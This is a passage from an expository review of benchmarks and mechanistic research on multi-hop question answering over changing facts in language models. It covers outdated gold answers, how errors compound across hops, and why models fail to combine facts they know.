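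Thede and colleagues use only changed triples so that a model has received both facts as updates before it has to combine them. This makes the test fair, but it excludes most of the ways in which a chained answer goes out of date. Ronaldo stayed at Al-Nassr while the club changed coaches, so only one of the two links changed, and WikiBigEdit's program would never join them. It would also never join the triples about Phil Neal and his son's occupation. EvoWiki is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a footballer's coach.

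The program counts a triple as changed if an editor added or altered it in 2024, even if the fact itself is much older. The triples in the podcast example qualify, although podcasts got their name in the 2000s and Apple has made the iPod from the beginning. Another of the benchmark's questions asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, a Persian mathematician and poet who died in the twelfth century. Thede and colleagues examined the 10,409 pairs, roughly 2% of the total, for which Wikidata provided dates for the underlying facts. Many of the facts were recent, but a large share belonged to earlier periods. The benchmark is therefore better suited to testing whether a model can absorb new information than whether it keeps up with events.

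*DynaQuest*, a dataset from 2025, uses Wikipedia pages instead of copies of Wikidata. Its program compares versions of a page's infobox, the panel of key facts beside many articles, and generates questions from the differences. This has the same limitation as comparing Wikidata entries, because an edit may record an event from last week or correct a mistake from years ago.

### What happens when nobody updates the answers

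Most benchmarks have no refresh procedure. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five benchmarks published between 2017 and 2023 that are still widely used. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change, and a search program looked up the current answers, which the researchers compared with the gold answers. One gold answer from 2023 gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it.

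As of 19 July 2025, the share of time-sensitive gold answers that no longer matched the looked-up answers was 24% in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ. Age alone doesn't explain the differences, since Natural Questions and BoolQ both date from 2019. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the method, because when human reviewers checked 105 of the looked-up answers, about one in ten didn't accurately reflect the evidence that the search had found. The BoolQ figure is particularly doubtful because the questions are yes/no, and even random answers would disagree with only about half of the gold answers.

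Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the gold answer was outdated. This happened on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The highest rate, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, may be inflated because the same model extracted the "current" answers from the search results, which could make its own answers more likely to match them. Among the models that had no role in the search, the highest rate was just under 20%.

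All eight models in the study were small by 2025 standards, and none was a reasoning model. More capable models are more likely to know the current answer, so outdated gold answers would probably lower their scores more. This could make their lead over weaker models look smaller in a ranking.

Supplying a document doesn't solve the problem if the document is as old as the gold answer. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question. Without the passages, the replies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the gold answers. With the passages, they matched the gold answers 12.2 points more often, so more of the model's score came from repeating old information.

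Most of the questions in these benchmarks ask for a single fact. Chained questions should go out of date faster because they depend on more facts that can change. If a quarter of all facts had changed and the changes were independent, 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, of two-hop chains would contain at least one changed fact. Some of these chains would still have the right gold answer. If Ronaldo moved to another Saudi club, the answer to a question about his club's country would stay the same.

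In October 2026, Hu, Singh and colleagues found the same problem in newer benchmarks (*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*). Their project, TREK, combines 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing datasets, FreshQA, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. Of these questions, 112 refer to 2025 or 2026. Before blaming a model for a wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the gold answer was right.

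Two reviewers checked the answers using a written procedure. They first established which date a question refers to, using the benchmark's own convention rather than the day of the review. They then looked for evidence that the gold answer was true at that date. They kept the date of an event separate from the date of the page reporting it, since an article published in 2026 may describe the situation in 2024. If the gold answer failed this check, they recorded an annotation error. If the gold answer was right but the grading program had rejected a correct reply, they recorded a grader error.

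Evolving knowledge caused 86% of the annotation errors. In 76% of the errors the answer had changed, and in another 10% the web pages cited as evidence no longer supported it. The 86% is a share of the errors, not of the 144 questions, so it doesn't mean that most gold answers were wrong. The figure would be lower for a benchmark with more stable facts, because Hu and colleagues selected questions whose answers change quickly. Since they looked for these errors among replies marked as wrong, they could have missed outdated gold answers that the models repeated.

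EvoWiki avoids the problem of changing web pages by storing the supporting text with each question. Hu and colleagues partly address changing answers in the questions from FreshQA and SealQA by telling the model which year to answer for, and to take "currently" as the end of that year if a more precise date is necessary. But a gold answer recorded in May may be wrong for December. In 2024, the correct answer for "the coach of Ronaldo's club" was Castro in May and Pioli at the end of the year.

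Grading can make the problem of outdated gold answers worse. For the FreshQA questions, Hu and colleagues instruct the grading model to use the supplied gold answers rather than newer facts. Without this rule, the same reply might pass one month and fail the next, depending on which model grades it. But the rule also requires the grading model to reject a correct reply when the gold answer is out of date. Hu and colleagues kept the faulty gold answers when they calculated the models' scores, so the scores probably understate how often the models were right.

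## How errors add up across hops

Once a benchmark's gold answers are correct, the simplest way to estimate how much accuracy falls with each extra hop is to multiply the accuracies of the individual hops. If a model answers 80% of single-hop questions correctly, and getting one hop right doesn't change its chance of getting the next one right, it should correctly answer 64% of two-hop questions (0.8 × 0.8) and about 51% of three-hop questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

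A model with accuracy p on single hops should generally score pⁿ on chains of n hops. Over two hops, 95% accuracy would fall to about 90% and 10% would fall to 1%, so weaker models lose a larger share of their accuracy. In published results on changing facts, models usually answer far more chained questions correctly than this estimate predicts, and in one benchmark they did better on some chained questions than on single ones.

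### What multiplication leaves out

The bridge entity that a model uses is either right or wrong, so its correct answers to two-hop questions have two sources:

P(correct) = P(bridge right) × P(answer right given bridge right) + P(bridge wrong) × P(answer right given bridge wrong)

P is a probability, measured in practice as a share of the questions, and a missing bridge counts as wrong. The equation holds for every model and every test. If a model answers without writing down the bridge, the best available evidence of which bridge it used is its answer when asked the first hop alone.

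The 64% estimate also assumes that the model is as accurate on the second hop after a correct bridge as it is on second hops in general, and that a wrong bridge never leads to a correct answer.

A model that is 80% accurate on each single hop can get a range of scores on the chained question. Suppose it is asked 100 questions about the league in which a footballer's club plays, and it names the right club for 80 of them. If it knows the league for 80% of those clubs, it gets 64 questions right. But the clubs it can connect to a player are probably ones it knows well, so it might know the league for 90% of them, which gives 72. Its overall accuracy on leagues could still be 80% if it knew the league for only 8 of the other 20 clubs. If 5 of the 20 wrong clubs it names also happen to play in the right league, the score rises to 77.

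### Why hops succeed and fail together

Fame is probably the main reason accuracy on one hop is related to accuracy on the next. A model trained on a lot of text about Ronaldo has also been trained on a lot about his clubs and their coaches, while a lower-division player is likely to have an obscure club and coach. Thede and colleagues estimated how often the names in their questions occur in training text by counting them in a large public collection of such text. All five models they tested did better on questions about more frequent names. Wikipedia page views, another measure of fame, had no clear relation to accuracy in their data, although Tang and colleagues did find one for stable facts.

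This link between hops matters most when a model's average accuracy is low. For example, if a tenth of a test's questions concern famous people, and a model gets 90% of hops right for them and 3% for everyone else, its single-hop accuracy is 11.7%. If hops are independent within each group, the model answers 81% of the two-hop questions about famous people and almost none of the others, for a total of 8.2%. Squaring the 11.7% average would give only 1.4%.

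The difference between the two figures is the variance of the accuracy across questions, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

At one extreme, every question is equally hard, and the two-hop score is the square of the single-hop score. At the other, the model knows everything about some subjects and nothing about the rest, and the two scores are equal. Uneven knowledge alone can't raise the two-hop score any further, because that score can't exceed the accuracy on either hop unless wrong bridges sometimes lead to right answers.

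A training cutoff can also cause errors on both hops of a chain. Training data that ends in mid-2022 includes neither Ronaldo's move to Al-Nassr nor Luís Castro's appointment there, so a model trained on it will miss both hops. The same will happen with every other chain whose facts both changed after the cutoff.

The other assumption, that a wrong bridge always leads to a wrong answer, fails when there are few possible answers. If the answer is a country or a political party, for example, a model has a good chance of guessing it. Suppose a model finds the right bridge for 30% of questions and answers 80% of those correctly. When the bridge is wrong, it still guesses the right answer a quarter of the time. It then gets 24% of all questions right by using the right bridge and another 17.5% by guessing, so about two in five of its correct answers are guesses.

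A wrong bridge can also lead to the right answer, if it shares the property that the question asks about. A model that places the 1976 Summer Olympics in Australia instead of Canada will still name the host country's monarch correctly, because Elizabeth II was queen of both.

A model may know two facts but fail to combine them. Researchers call the share of questions it misses this way the compositionality gap. These failures make a correct final answer less likely after a correct intermediate answer, while well-known entities in both hops make it more likely. A single multi-hop score can't separate the two effects.

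### Low scores that fall too little

PAT-Questions shows how far off the square can be. Meem and colleagues asked five models its questions without documents and marked the replies against the answers for December 2023, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Square of single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| Falcon-7B | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
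| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.7 | 9.3 | 1.4 |

All five multi-hop scores are more than six times the square of the corresponding single-hop score. In the invented test about famous people, the single-hop score was the same as GPT-3.5's and the multi-hop score was within about a point of GPT-3.5's, so shared fame alone could explain most of the discrepancy. But nobody has measured how GPT-3.5's knowledge was spread across the questions, and the benchmark's design could also explain the discrepancy in several ways.

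The two columns come from different questions. Squaring the single-hop score assumes that both hops are equally hard. In PAT-Questions, every single-hop question is about a changing fact, but many second hops ask about a fixed one, such as a birthplace. If GPT-3.5 found the right bridge in 11.7% of the chains and got nothing right without it, it must have answered 9.3 / 11.7, or 79%, of those second hops correctly, which is plausible for fixed facts about well-known people and clubs. The multi-hop questions may also be about well-known entities more often, since the program drops a question when Wikidata lacks the second fact.

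Refusals make the square of single-hop accuracy even less suitable as an estimate of two-hop accuracy. GPT-3.5 often replied that it had no real-time information, which counts as a wrong answer. Meem and colleagues found that it did this more often than it gave an outdated or incorrect answer. A model either refuses or answers the whole question, however many hops it has. Suppose a model refuses 80% of all questions about the present and, when it does answer, gets each hop right half the time. It then scores 10% on single-hop questions and 5% on two-hop ones. Squaring the 10% gives only 1%, because it applies the 20% response rate twice.

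The single-hop score therefore measures a mixture of knowledge and willingness to answer. Meem and colleagues also found that prompting GPT-3.5 to write out its reasoning raised its multi-hop score from 9.3% to 16.0%, above the 11.7% it scored on single-hop questions without such a prompt. If the model had known only 11.7% of the bridges, it could hardly have answered 16.0% of the chains. Llama-2-7B rose from 5.3% to 11.2%, also above its single-hop score. The researchers traced the improvement to questions whose answers hadn't changed in the past year and which the models already knew.

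Outdated facts seem to explain fewer of GPT-3.5's errors than one might expect. The model scored 13.6% on single-hop questions and 9.7% on multi-hop ones when graded against the answers for December 2021, just before its knowledge cutoff. These scores were only slightly higher than those for December 2023, so most of its failures must have had some other cause, such as a refusal or a fact it had never learned.

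### Chained questions that were easier than single ones

EvoWiki separates facts that stayed the same from facts that changed, which makes its results harder to explain. Tang and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral, without documents. Their exact-match scores in per cent were:

| Category | Llama, single-hop | Llama, multi-hop | Mistral, single-hop | Mistral, multi-hop |
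|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 31.6 | 22.2 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| Evolved | 7.0 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| Uncharted | 10.8 | 17.9 | 10.0 | 18.9 |

On stable facts, chained questions were harder than single lookups, but the drop was much smaller than multiplying the accuracy of each hop would predict (31.6% squared is 10%). On evolved facts, Llama's score doubled from single to chained questions, and Mistral's nearly tripled. Both models also scored higher on chained questions about uncharted facts, which were new to Wikidata. This increase is unlikely to be a fluke because it appears in both models and both categories.

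Shared fame can't explain why the two-hop score is higher than the single-hop score, because it can raise the two-hop score only to the single-hop level. Either the chains contain easier hops than the single-hop questions do, or many wrong bridges lead to right answers. Obscure subjects don't explain the low single-hop scores, because the Wikipedia pages behind the evolved questions averaged more than twice as many views as those behind the stable ones.

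A likely explanation, inferred from the way the benchmark works, is that a chain in the evolved category also contains stable facts. A single-hop question in that category asks directly for the new value, such as a person's latest employer, and a model that missed the change has no other way to get it right. A chain may start or end with a fact that hasn't changed for decades. If so, adding a hop to a hard question about a recent change often makes the last step easier, while adding one to an easy question about a stable fact can only make it harder. Multi-hop scores also vary less across the three categories, which fits this explanation. Llama's range from 14.0% to 22.2%, compared with 7.0% to 31.6% for single-hop questions.

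Outdated bridges may also account for part of the reversal. If a researcher has moved from Oxford to Cambridge, a model that still places her at Oxford will name the wrong employer but still give the right country for her employer. Outdated answers are common in this test. When Tang and colleagues also accepted them on the single-hop evolved questions, Llama's score rose from 7.0% to 24.6%, so nearly 18% of its replies were outdated. Suppose Llama had the same rates of right and outdated answers on the bridges of the evolved chains, and every right bridge led to a right final answer. The outdated bridges would then supply the missing seven points if two in five of them also led to right final answers.

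Guessing could have a similar effect. Single-hop questions about people often ask for one of thousands of employers or clubs, while a chain that continues from there may end with a country or a language, which is easier to guess. Some of the longer chains also have shortcuts that let a model skip a hop.

If outdated bridges cause the reversal, it should be strongest in chains where an early hop has changed and weak where only the last one has. If guessing is responsible instead, the reversal should depend on how many answers the last relation allows, whichever hop changed. The published averages don't group the chains in either way. They do suggest that the cause lies in what the models remember, because single-hop questions were easier in every category once Tang and colleagues supplied the right sentences.

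### Scoring each hop of the same question

A fair comparison needs the model's score on each hop of the same chained question, with the same date, prompt type and marking throughout. In the Ronaldo example, the second-hop question has to name Al-Nassr so that a mistake about the club doesn't carry over.

The combination of results then points to a cause:

| Ronaldo's club | Al-Nassr's coach | Chained question | Likely explanation |
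|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | The model knows both facts and combines them |
| right | right | wrong | It knows both facts but fails to combine them |
| right | wrong | wrong | It lacks the second fact or has an outdated one |
| wrong | right | wrong | It lacks the first fact or has an outdated one |
| wrong | either | right | It guessed, or a wrong bridge led to the right answer |

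The share of questions where the model gets both hops right is the score it would reach if it always combined correct hops successfully and never got the final answer right by chance. This share replaces the square of single-hop accuracy and doesn't assume that the hops are independent. It is also measured on the test's own questions, so easy second hops can't distort it.

A model may name the right club when a question is worded one way and the wrong club when it is worded another way, so it is safer to test each hop with several wordings. Refusals should be counted separately, because a model that declines the question about Ronaldo's club may still contain the answer.

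PAT-Questions stores its bridge entities, so a tester could write many of the missing questions from existing templates. Meem and colleagues report only the average for each group.

### Adding one hop to the Olympic questions

TDBench comes closer to a fair comparison. Its two-hop questions about the leaders of Olympic hosts name the Games by year and its three-hop ones by number, so only the step from number to year is new. Kim and colleagues tested eight models without documents. The last column of this table divides the three-hop score by the two-hop score:

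| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7 | 33.8 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 57.1 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 90.4 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.9 | 82.8 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 80.8 | 60.1 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 79.8 | 48.0 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 0.87 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 11.1 | 0.15 |

If accuracies multiplied, the ratio of a model's accuracy on the longer questions to its accuracy on the shorter ones would equal its accuracy at turning a number into a year. The ratio ranges from 15% for Granite, a small IBM model, to slightly over 100% for GPT-4o, which is impossible for an accuracy. The percentages are consistent with 198 questions of each kind, which would mean GPT-4o answered seven more of the longer questions correctly, a difference that may be due to chance or wording. The extra hop apparently did not lower GPT-4o's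 score but halved GPT-3.5's, so a fixed penalty per hop would not describe either model.

Kim and colleagues also publish error rates for individual hops. Hᵢ is the share of cases in which a model hallucinates, or states something false, on hop i + 1 after getting hop i right. For two-hop questions, H₁ is therefore the share of replies with the wrong leader among those with the right host country and date. GPT-4o's H₁ is 0.0%, which the researchers take to mean that it almost always knew the leader once it had the host.

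Other models' rates are hard to reconcile with this definition. Llama-3.1-70B has an H₁ of 68.8% on two-hop questions but gave the wrong leader in only 8.1% of its replies. If H₁ is the share of replies with the right host that had the wrong leader, then at most 8.1 / 68.8, or about 12%, of all its replies had the right host. It seems unlikely that a model could name the right leader 92% of the time but identify the host so rarely.

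The paper also describes H₁ as the rate at "the first hop", but that doesn't explain the results either, because a model that gets 69% of the hosts wrong shouldn't get 92% of the leaders right. The prompt asked for concise answers, so many replies may have left out the host, and the program may have counted those as errors. Whatever the reason, the rates are too unreliable to use in the equation for P(correct).

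For some models, these rates are at least consistent with the final scores. On three-hop questions, GPT-3.5 has an H₁ of 8.5% and an H₂ of 7.6%. At those rates, it would get from the right Games to the right leader about 85% of the time (0.915 × 0.924). Its score was only 33.8%, so it can have found the right Games at most 40% of the time. Most of its errors would then have occurred in the step from number to year, which has no published error rate.

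The same model can also score quite differently depending on the prompt. Kim and colleagues repeated the two-hop test with four worked examples that spelled out the date, the host and the leader, and counted only replies that had both the right leader and the right dates. GPT-4 rose from 67.2% to 92.4%, while GPT-3.5 fell from 63.1% to 39.4%. Six of the eight models improved. Part of the gain may come from the examples showing how to state dates, but the models' knowledge of Olympic hosts can't have changed between the two tests, so a chained score depends on how a model answers as well as on the facts it has.

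### When the last hop decides

WikiBigEdit provides the other set of per-hop results. Before updating any model, Thede and colleagues split each two-hop chain into two separate questions and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the full chain. They tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters each. Accuracy on the second hop closely tracked multi-hop accuracy, and the first hop seemed to matter much less. The researchers conclude that a model can answer the chained questions if it knows the individual facts.

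The equation for P(correct) suggests why the second hop might dominate. Write b for the share of right bridges, h for the accuracy after a right bridge, and g for the accuracy after a wrong one:

score = b × h + (1 − b) × g

If b and h are 50% and g is 40%, the score is 45%. Raising b by ten points increases the score to only 46%, because the gain is proportional to the difference between h and g, and here the final answer is right almost as often after a wrong bridge as after a right one. An easier second relation raises both h and g, and raising each by ten points adds ten points to the score.

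Some WikiBigEdit chains probably have a small difference of this kind. One example given to the question-writing program asks who owns the kind of thing that the company Intelligent Land Investments is, and the answer is "entrepreneur". A model could guess that from the word "owns" without working out the bridge. Another example asks for the highest point in Josef Novak's country of citizenship. The name sounds Czech, but the answer is Kékes, a mountain in Hungary, so a model that guessed the country from the name would get the mountain wrong. Scores on a test with many questions of the first type would depend almost entirely on the second hop.

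The comparison is limited because it uses averages over groups of questions. A model may score 50% on each hop and 45% on the chains even if its correct answers don't fall on the same questions. The groups could also cover different topics, some of which have both easier second hops and easier chains.

Overall multi-hop accuracy is again well above the square of single-hop accuracy. The five models scored between 41% and 50% on ordinary single-hop questions and between 35% and 44% on multi-hop questions. Llama-2-7B scored 49.9% on single-hop questions, which squares to 24.9%, but 43.9% on multi-hop questions. If its accuracy was 49.9% on each hop and the hops were independent, 38% of its wrong bridges would have had to lead to right answers, which seems too many. Shared fame must explain some of the difference, since the chains with higher scores also tended to involve names that appear often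 in training text.

The marking may also explain some of it. Thede and colleagues report "accuracy" without defining it as exact match, and list 82% of the questions as unsolved across the models. If that means none of the five models solved them, no model could have answered more than 18% fully correctly, and the scores of 41% to 50% would have to include partial credit. If it means at least one model failed, the figures don't conflict. Squaring a score that includes partial credit would be meaningless, because a partial answer to the first hop can't be used to find the answer to the second.

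### Newer models

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. No closed-book test appears to have scored models released in 2025 or 2026 on every hop of the same chained questions about changing facts. FreshQA, a 2023 benchmark that its maintainers update by hand, labels each of its 600 questions as one-hop or multi-hop. But the two groups contain different questions, so comparing their scores has the same weakness as comparing the two columns for PAT-Questions.

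Multiplying per-hop accuracies should give a less misleading estimate of two-hop accuracy for stronger models. Suppose both hops have accuracy p and are positively correlated, a wrong bridge answer never leads to the right final answer, and the model combines every pair of facts it knows. Two-hop accuracy then lies between p² and p. At 95% per hop, the range is about 90% to 95%, so p² is at most about five points too low. At 50%, the range is 25% to 50%. For facts that changed after the cutoff, however, even a very strong model may have a closed-book accuracy near zero on the hop that changed, so its average accuracy on other facts is a poor guide to its performance on such chains.

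The nearest recent evidence concerns facts that mostly don't change, with the necessary documents supplied. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had human annotators check every reasoning step in 2,598 replies from two Qwen3 models and one Ministral-3 model to questions from three older multi-hop datasets. In 79.3% of the replies, the documents and earlier steps supported every step. In 88.0%, the steps addressed the question and led to the submitted answer. Both were true of 73.7% of the replies, more than the 69.8% expected if the two properties were independent.

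The counts published by Chu and colleagues also give a rough idea of how often a right answer follows a faulty step. Of the 539 replies with at least one unsupported step, at least 187, more than a third, still ended with the correct answer. The share for wrong bridges is probably lower, because an unsupported step isn't necessarily false; a model may add something true from memory. But multiplying per-hop accuracies assumes that this share is zero, which is hard to justify.

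The annotators found 69 replies in which every hop was correct and the reasoning reached the right answer, but the model submitted a different one. For example, when asked whether the director of *Please Give* or of *Moonstruck* was born first, Qwen3-8B found both directors and both birth years, concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, and then answered "Please Give".

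## Why a model can know both facts and still miss the answer

When a model names both Ronaldo's club and the club's coach correctly but misses the chained question, the fault must lie in how it combines the two facts. Ofir Press and colleagues gave this failure a name and a measure in 2022. Their compositionality gap is the share of chained questions that a model misses although it answers every hop correctly on its own. Chains with a missing hop drop out of the calculation:

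gap = chains missed with every hop right ÷ all chains with every hop right

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ChronoQG's, gives the counts needed to work this out for two older models, GPT-J-6B (2021) and Meta's Llama-3-8B (2024). The questions come from MQuAKE, a benchmark that has up to four hops per question and lists the fact behind each hop.

| Model | Hops | Every hop right, chain right | Every hop right, chain wrong | Gap |
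|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 233 | 298 | 56% |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 133 | 366 | 73% |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 42 | 178 | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 59% |

Llama 3 knew both facts behind 1,029 two-hop questions but still missed 420 of them, or 41%. This count excludes questions where a model missed both the chain and at least one of its hops, of which there were 301 for Llama 3 and 562 for GPT-J. Including them would lower the share to 32% for Llama 3 and 27% for GPT-J. GPT-J, the weaker model, would then look better at combining facts only because it knew fewer of them.

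Llama 3's gap is no larger for four hops than for three, even though the fourth hop adds another chance to fail. This hints that the model doesn't always work through a chain one hop at a time.

### Two lookups in one pass

All the models discussed here are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates and passes to the next. Information can't return to an earlier layer until the model has produced its next token. Each fact seems to be stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers.

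To answer the Ronaldo question without writing out intermediate steps, the network has to do two lookups in sequence as the signal passes through its layers. Early layers turn "the team that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" into an internal representation of Al-Nassr. Later layers then have to use that representation to find the team's coach. If the fact about the coach is stored around layer 10 but the representation of Al-Nassr is complete only at layer 20, the second lookup comes too late, because the signal has already passed the layer that stores the coach.

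*Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Eden Biran and colleagues, is named for the idea that the second lookup can start too late in the model's layers to succeed. They copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gives the model another chance at the second lookup, and its answers to chained questions improved. The copying could not have helped if the model had lacked the second fact.

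The order in which a model's layers store facts can't explain every failure, though. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the first fact in a chain would be stored before the second in half of all cases. If layer order were the only problem, a model should answer at least half of its chained questions correctly, and probably more, since it may store some facts in several layers. Llama 3's 59% on two-hop questions fits that estimate, but several of the results below are far under 50%.

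The order of steps does not hold for every chain, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* examined the two models with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a blank slot in another prompt. The text the model then writes shows which entity the hidden state encoded. For two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at about the fifth layer on average and the final answer at about the tenth, as expected. For four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at about the fourth layer, before the first bridge entity, which appeared between the fifth and the sixth.

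The researchers propose that early layers retrieve many things associated with the question's words, and deeper layers select from them. If a question ends by asking for a capital city, the early layers retrieve some capitals before the network has worked out the country. Readings from early layers are noisy and can contain an entity's name by accident, but in Llama 3 the reversal on four-hop questions remained after filtering meant to remove such accidents. The proposed process would also explain why the gap stops growing, because a model that jumps to a likely answer doesn't need every link.

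It still seems fair to describe the two-hop questions that make up most temporal benchmarks as one lookup followed by another, but this description doesn't explain why the second lookup so often fails.

### A small model trained from scratch

Testing this on a commercial model is difficult because outsiders don't know what text it was trained on. The answer to a two-hop question may have been in that text, in which case the model needs no second lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training a small transformer only on an invented world.

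Their world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all of them meaningless symbols. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts. The eight-layer model was trained on all of these facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. The researchers built the questions from only 95% of the facts, so the model learned the other 2,000 individually, without any examples that used them in a chain.

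The test questions were all new combinations. They fall into four groups, depending on whether the fact behind each hop had appeared in practice chains:

| First hop | Second hop | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in chains | Practised in chains | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised in chains | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised in chains | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
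| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary model first memorised its practice questions. Much later in training, it began to answer new combinations of practised facts, and later still, questions whose first hop had not appeared in practice. When the second hop was a fact it had seen only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, even though it could state that fact without error.

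For example, such a model could use a player's transfer in a chain even if no chain in its training had included that transfer. But it could use the fact that Castro coaches Al-Nassr as a second hop only if another chain in its training had included that fact, such as one about the coach of a teammate's club.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues traced the network's switch from the first hop to the second to layer 5. They replaced the bridge entity's hidden state there with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. In the example, this would mean taking the representation of Al-Nassr produced by a teammate's name and using it in the question about Ronaldo. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. As the swaps began to succeed, first with hidden states from practised facts and later with those from unpractised ones, the model also began to answer new chains.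 So the model learns to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it, and this makes the first hop reliable.

The second hop fails for a different reason. When the model learns "Al-Nassr, head coach, Castro" as a single fact, "Al-Nassr" is in the input, and the lower layers have found Castro by the time they have processed the relation. The upper layers only have to convert that result into output. In a chain, the upper layers receive Al-Nassr as a hidden state and have to look up the coach themselves, which learning the single fact never required. A linear formula could predict the final layer's state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for chains, which suggests that the upper layers do more computation in a chain.

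Two repairs support this diagnosis. In one, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the 2,000 unpractised facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. This substantially improved the two failing groups, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions.

The other repair changes the network into a looped transformer, which passes the signal through the same layers more than once. Here the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the layers that look up a coach from the word "Al-Nassr" run again with the hidden state for Al-Nassr as their input. Because the same weights must handle both the word and the hidden state, the network learns to represent them alike. The similarity between the bridge entity's representations at layer 5 and layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they point in the same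 direction.

The table's last column shows results from the invented world. The repair also works on real language, but less completely. The same looped design reached 79% on sentences drawn from Wikidata facts when only the second hop was unpractised, and 66% when both hops were. A version built like Meta's Llama models reached 74% and 62%.

### Practice with one person doesn't help with the next

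Language models don't normally train on hundreds of thousands of two-hop questions. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested how much such training helps. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question asks when someone's closest friend was born.

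A small model trained only on the biographies answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Multiplying the accuracies of the two hops predicts 94%. The model fell about 99% short of that prediction, far worse than Llama 3's 41% shortfall, and the gap was just as large in models with 354 million and 774 million parameters.

The researchers then added text that connected two facts about some of the people. They tried nine mixtures, some in ordinary sentences and some in triples. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about these people. For people who had appeared only in single biographies, the score stayed at 1% to 2% with every mixture. Scores on three-hop questions stayed at that level for all the people.

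This agrees with the last row of Zhang and colleagues' table. Karmim and colleagues gave people friends and enemies only within their own group, so for any chain about the second group, the model had seen each fact only on its own. The model's skill at chaining seems to be tied to the particular facts it has practised chaining, rather than general.

The wording of the practice text also mattered. Sentences that named the bridge entity, roughly "X's friend is Y, and Y was born in May", had no effect by themselves. Sentences that left it out, as in "X's friend was born in May", raised the score to 54%, and triples that left it out raised the score to 71%. The model apparently learns to combine facts without stating the bridge entity only from text that also omits it. News articles usually name the club when they discuss a player's coach, so ordinary text may offer less of this kind of practice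 than expected.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies separate facts more than web text does. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether models could learn to combine related facts by seeing them near each other in long documents. Experiments on larger models suggest that they can.

### New facts in larger models

Balesni and colleagues tested four models that had already been trained on much of the web: Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's similar Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 693 couples and assigned a birth city to one partner in each, for example "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then trained the models further on each individual fact in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the chained question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and with the steps written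 out. After training, the researchers asked the models the chained question about the other 243 couples.

All four models had learned the single facts. They answered the chained questions well when allowed to write out the steps, but did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately. The two models whose internal scores were available gave the right city about as low a probability as a city picked at random from the other questions.

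Balesni and colleagues used the same setup to test whether the second lookup comes too late. They trained the first fact of each pair only into Llama 3's lower layers and the second only into layers above them, so that the facts had to be in the right order. The model still failed. Adding a training signal that pushed the network to form the bridge entity at layer 10 didn't help either. Having the facts in the right order may therefore be necessary, but it isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues' account fits better, since the second facts about these 243 couples had never been part of a chain.

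The models did succeed when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when they had to combine a new fact with one they already had from their original training. For example, a model that learned that a certain Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of that language without writing "Python" first.

In the Kevin example, the first hop is the new fact and the second is the old one. The second row of Zhang and colleagues' table has the same arrangement, with an unpractised first hop and a well-practised second one. Many web texts refer to Python's creator indirectly, so the model has had practice with that fact.

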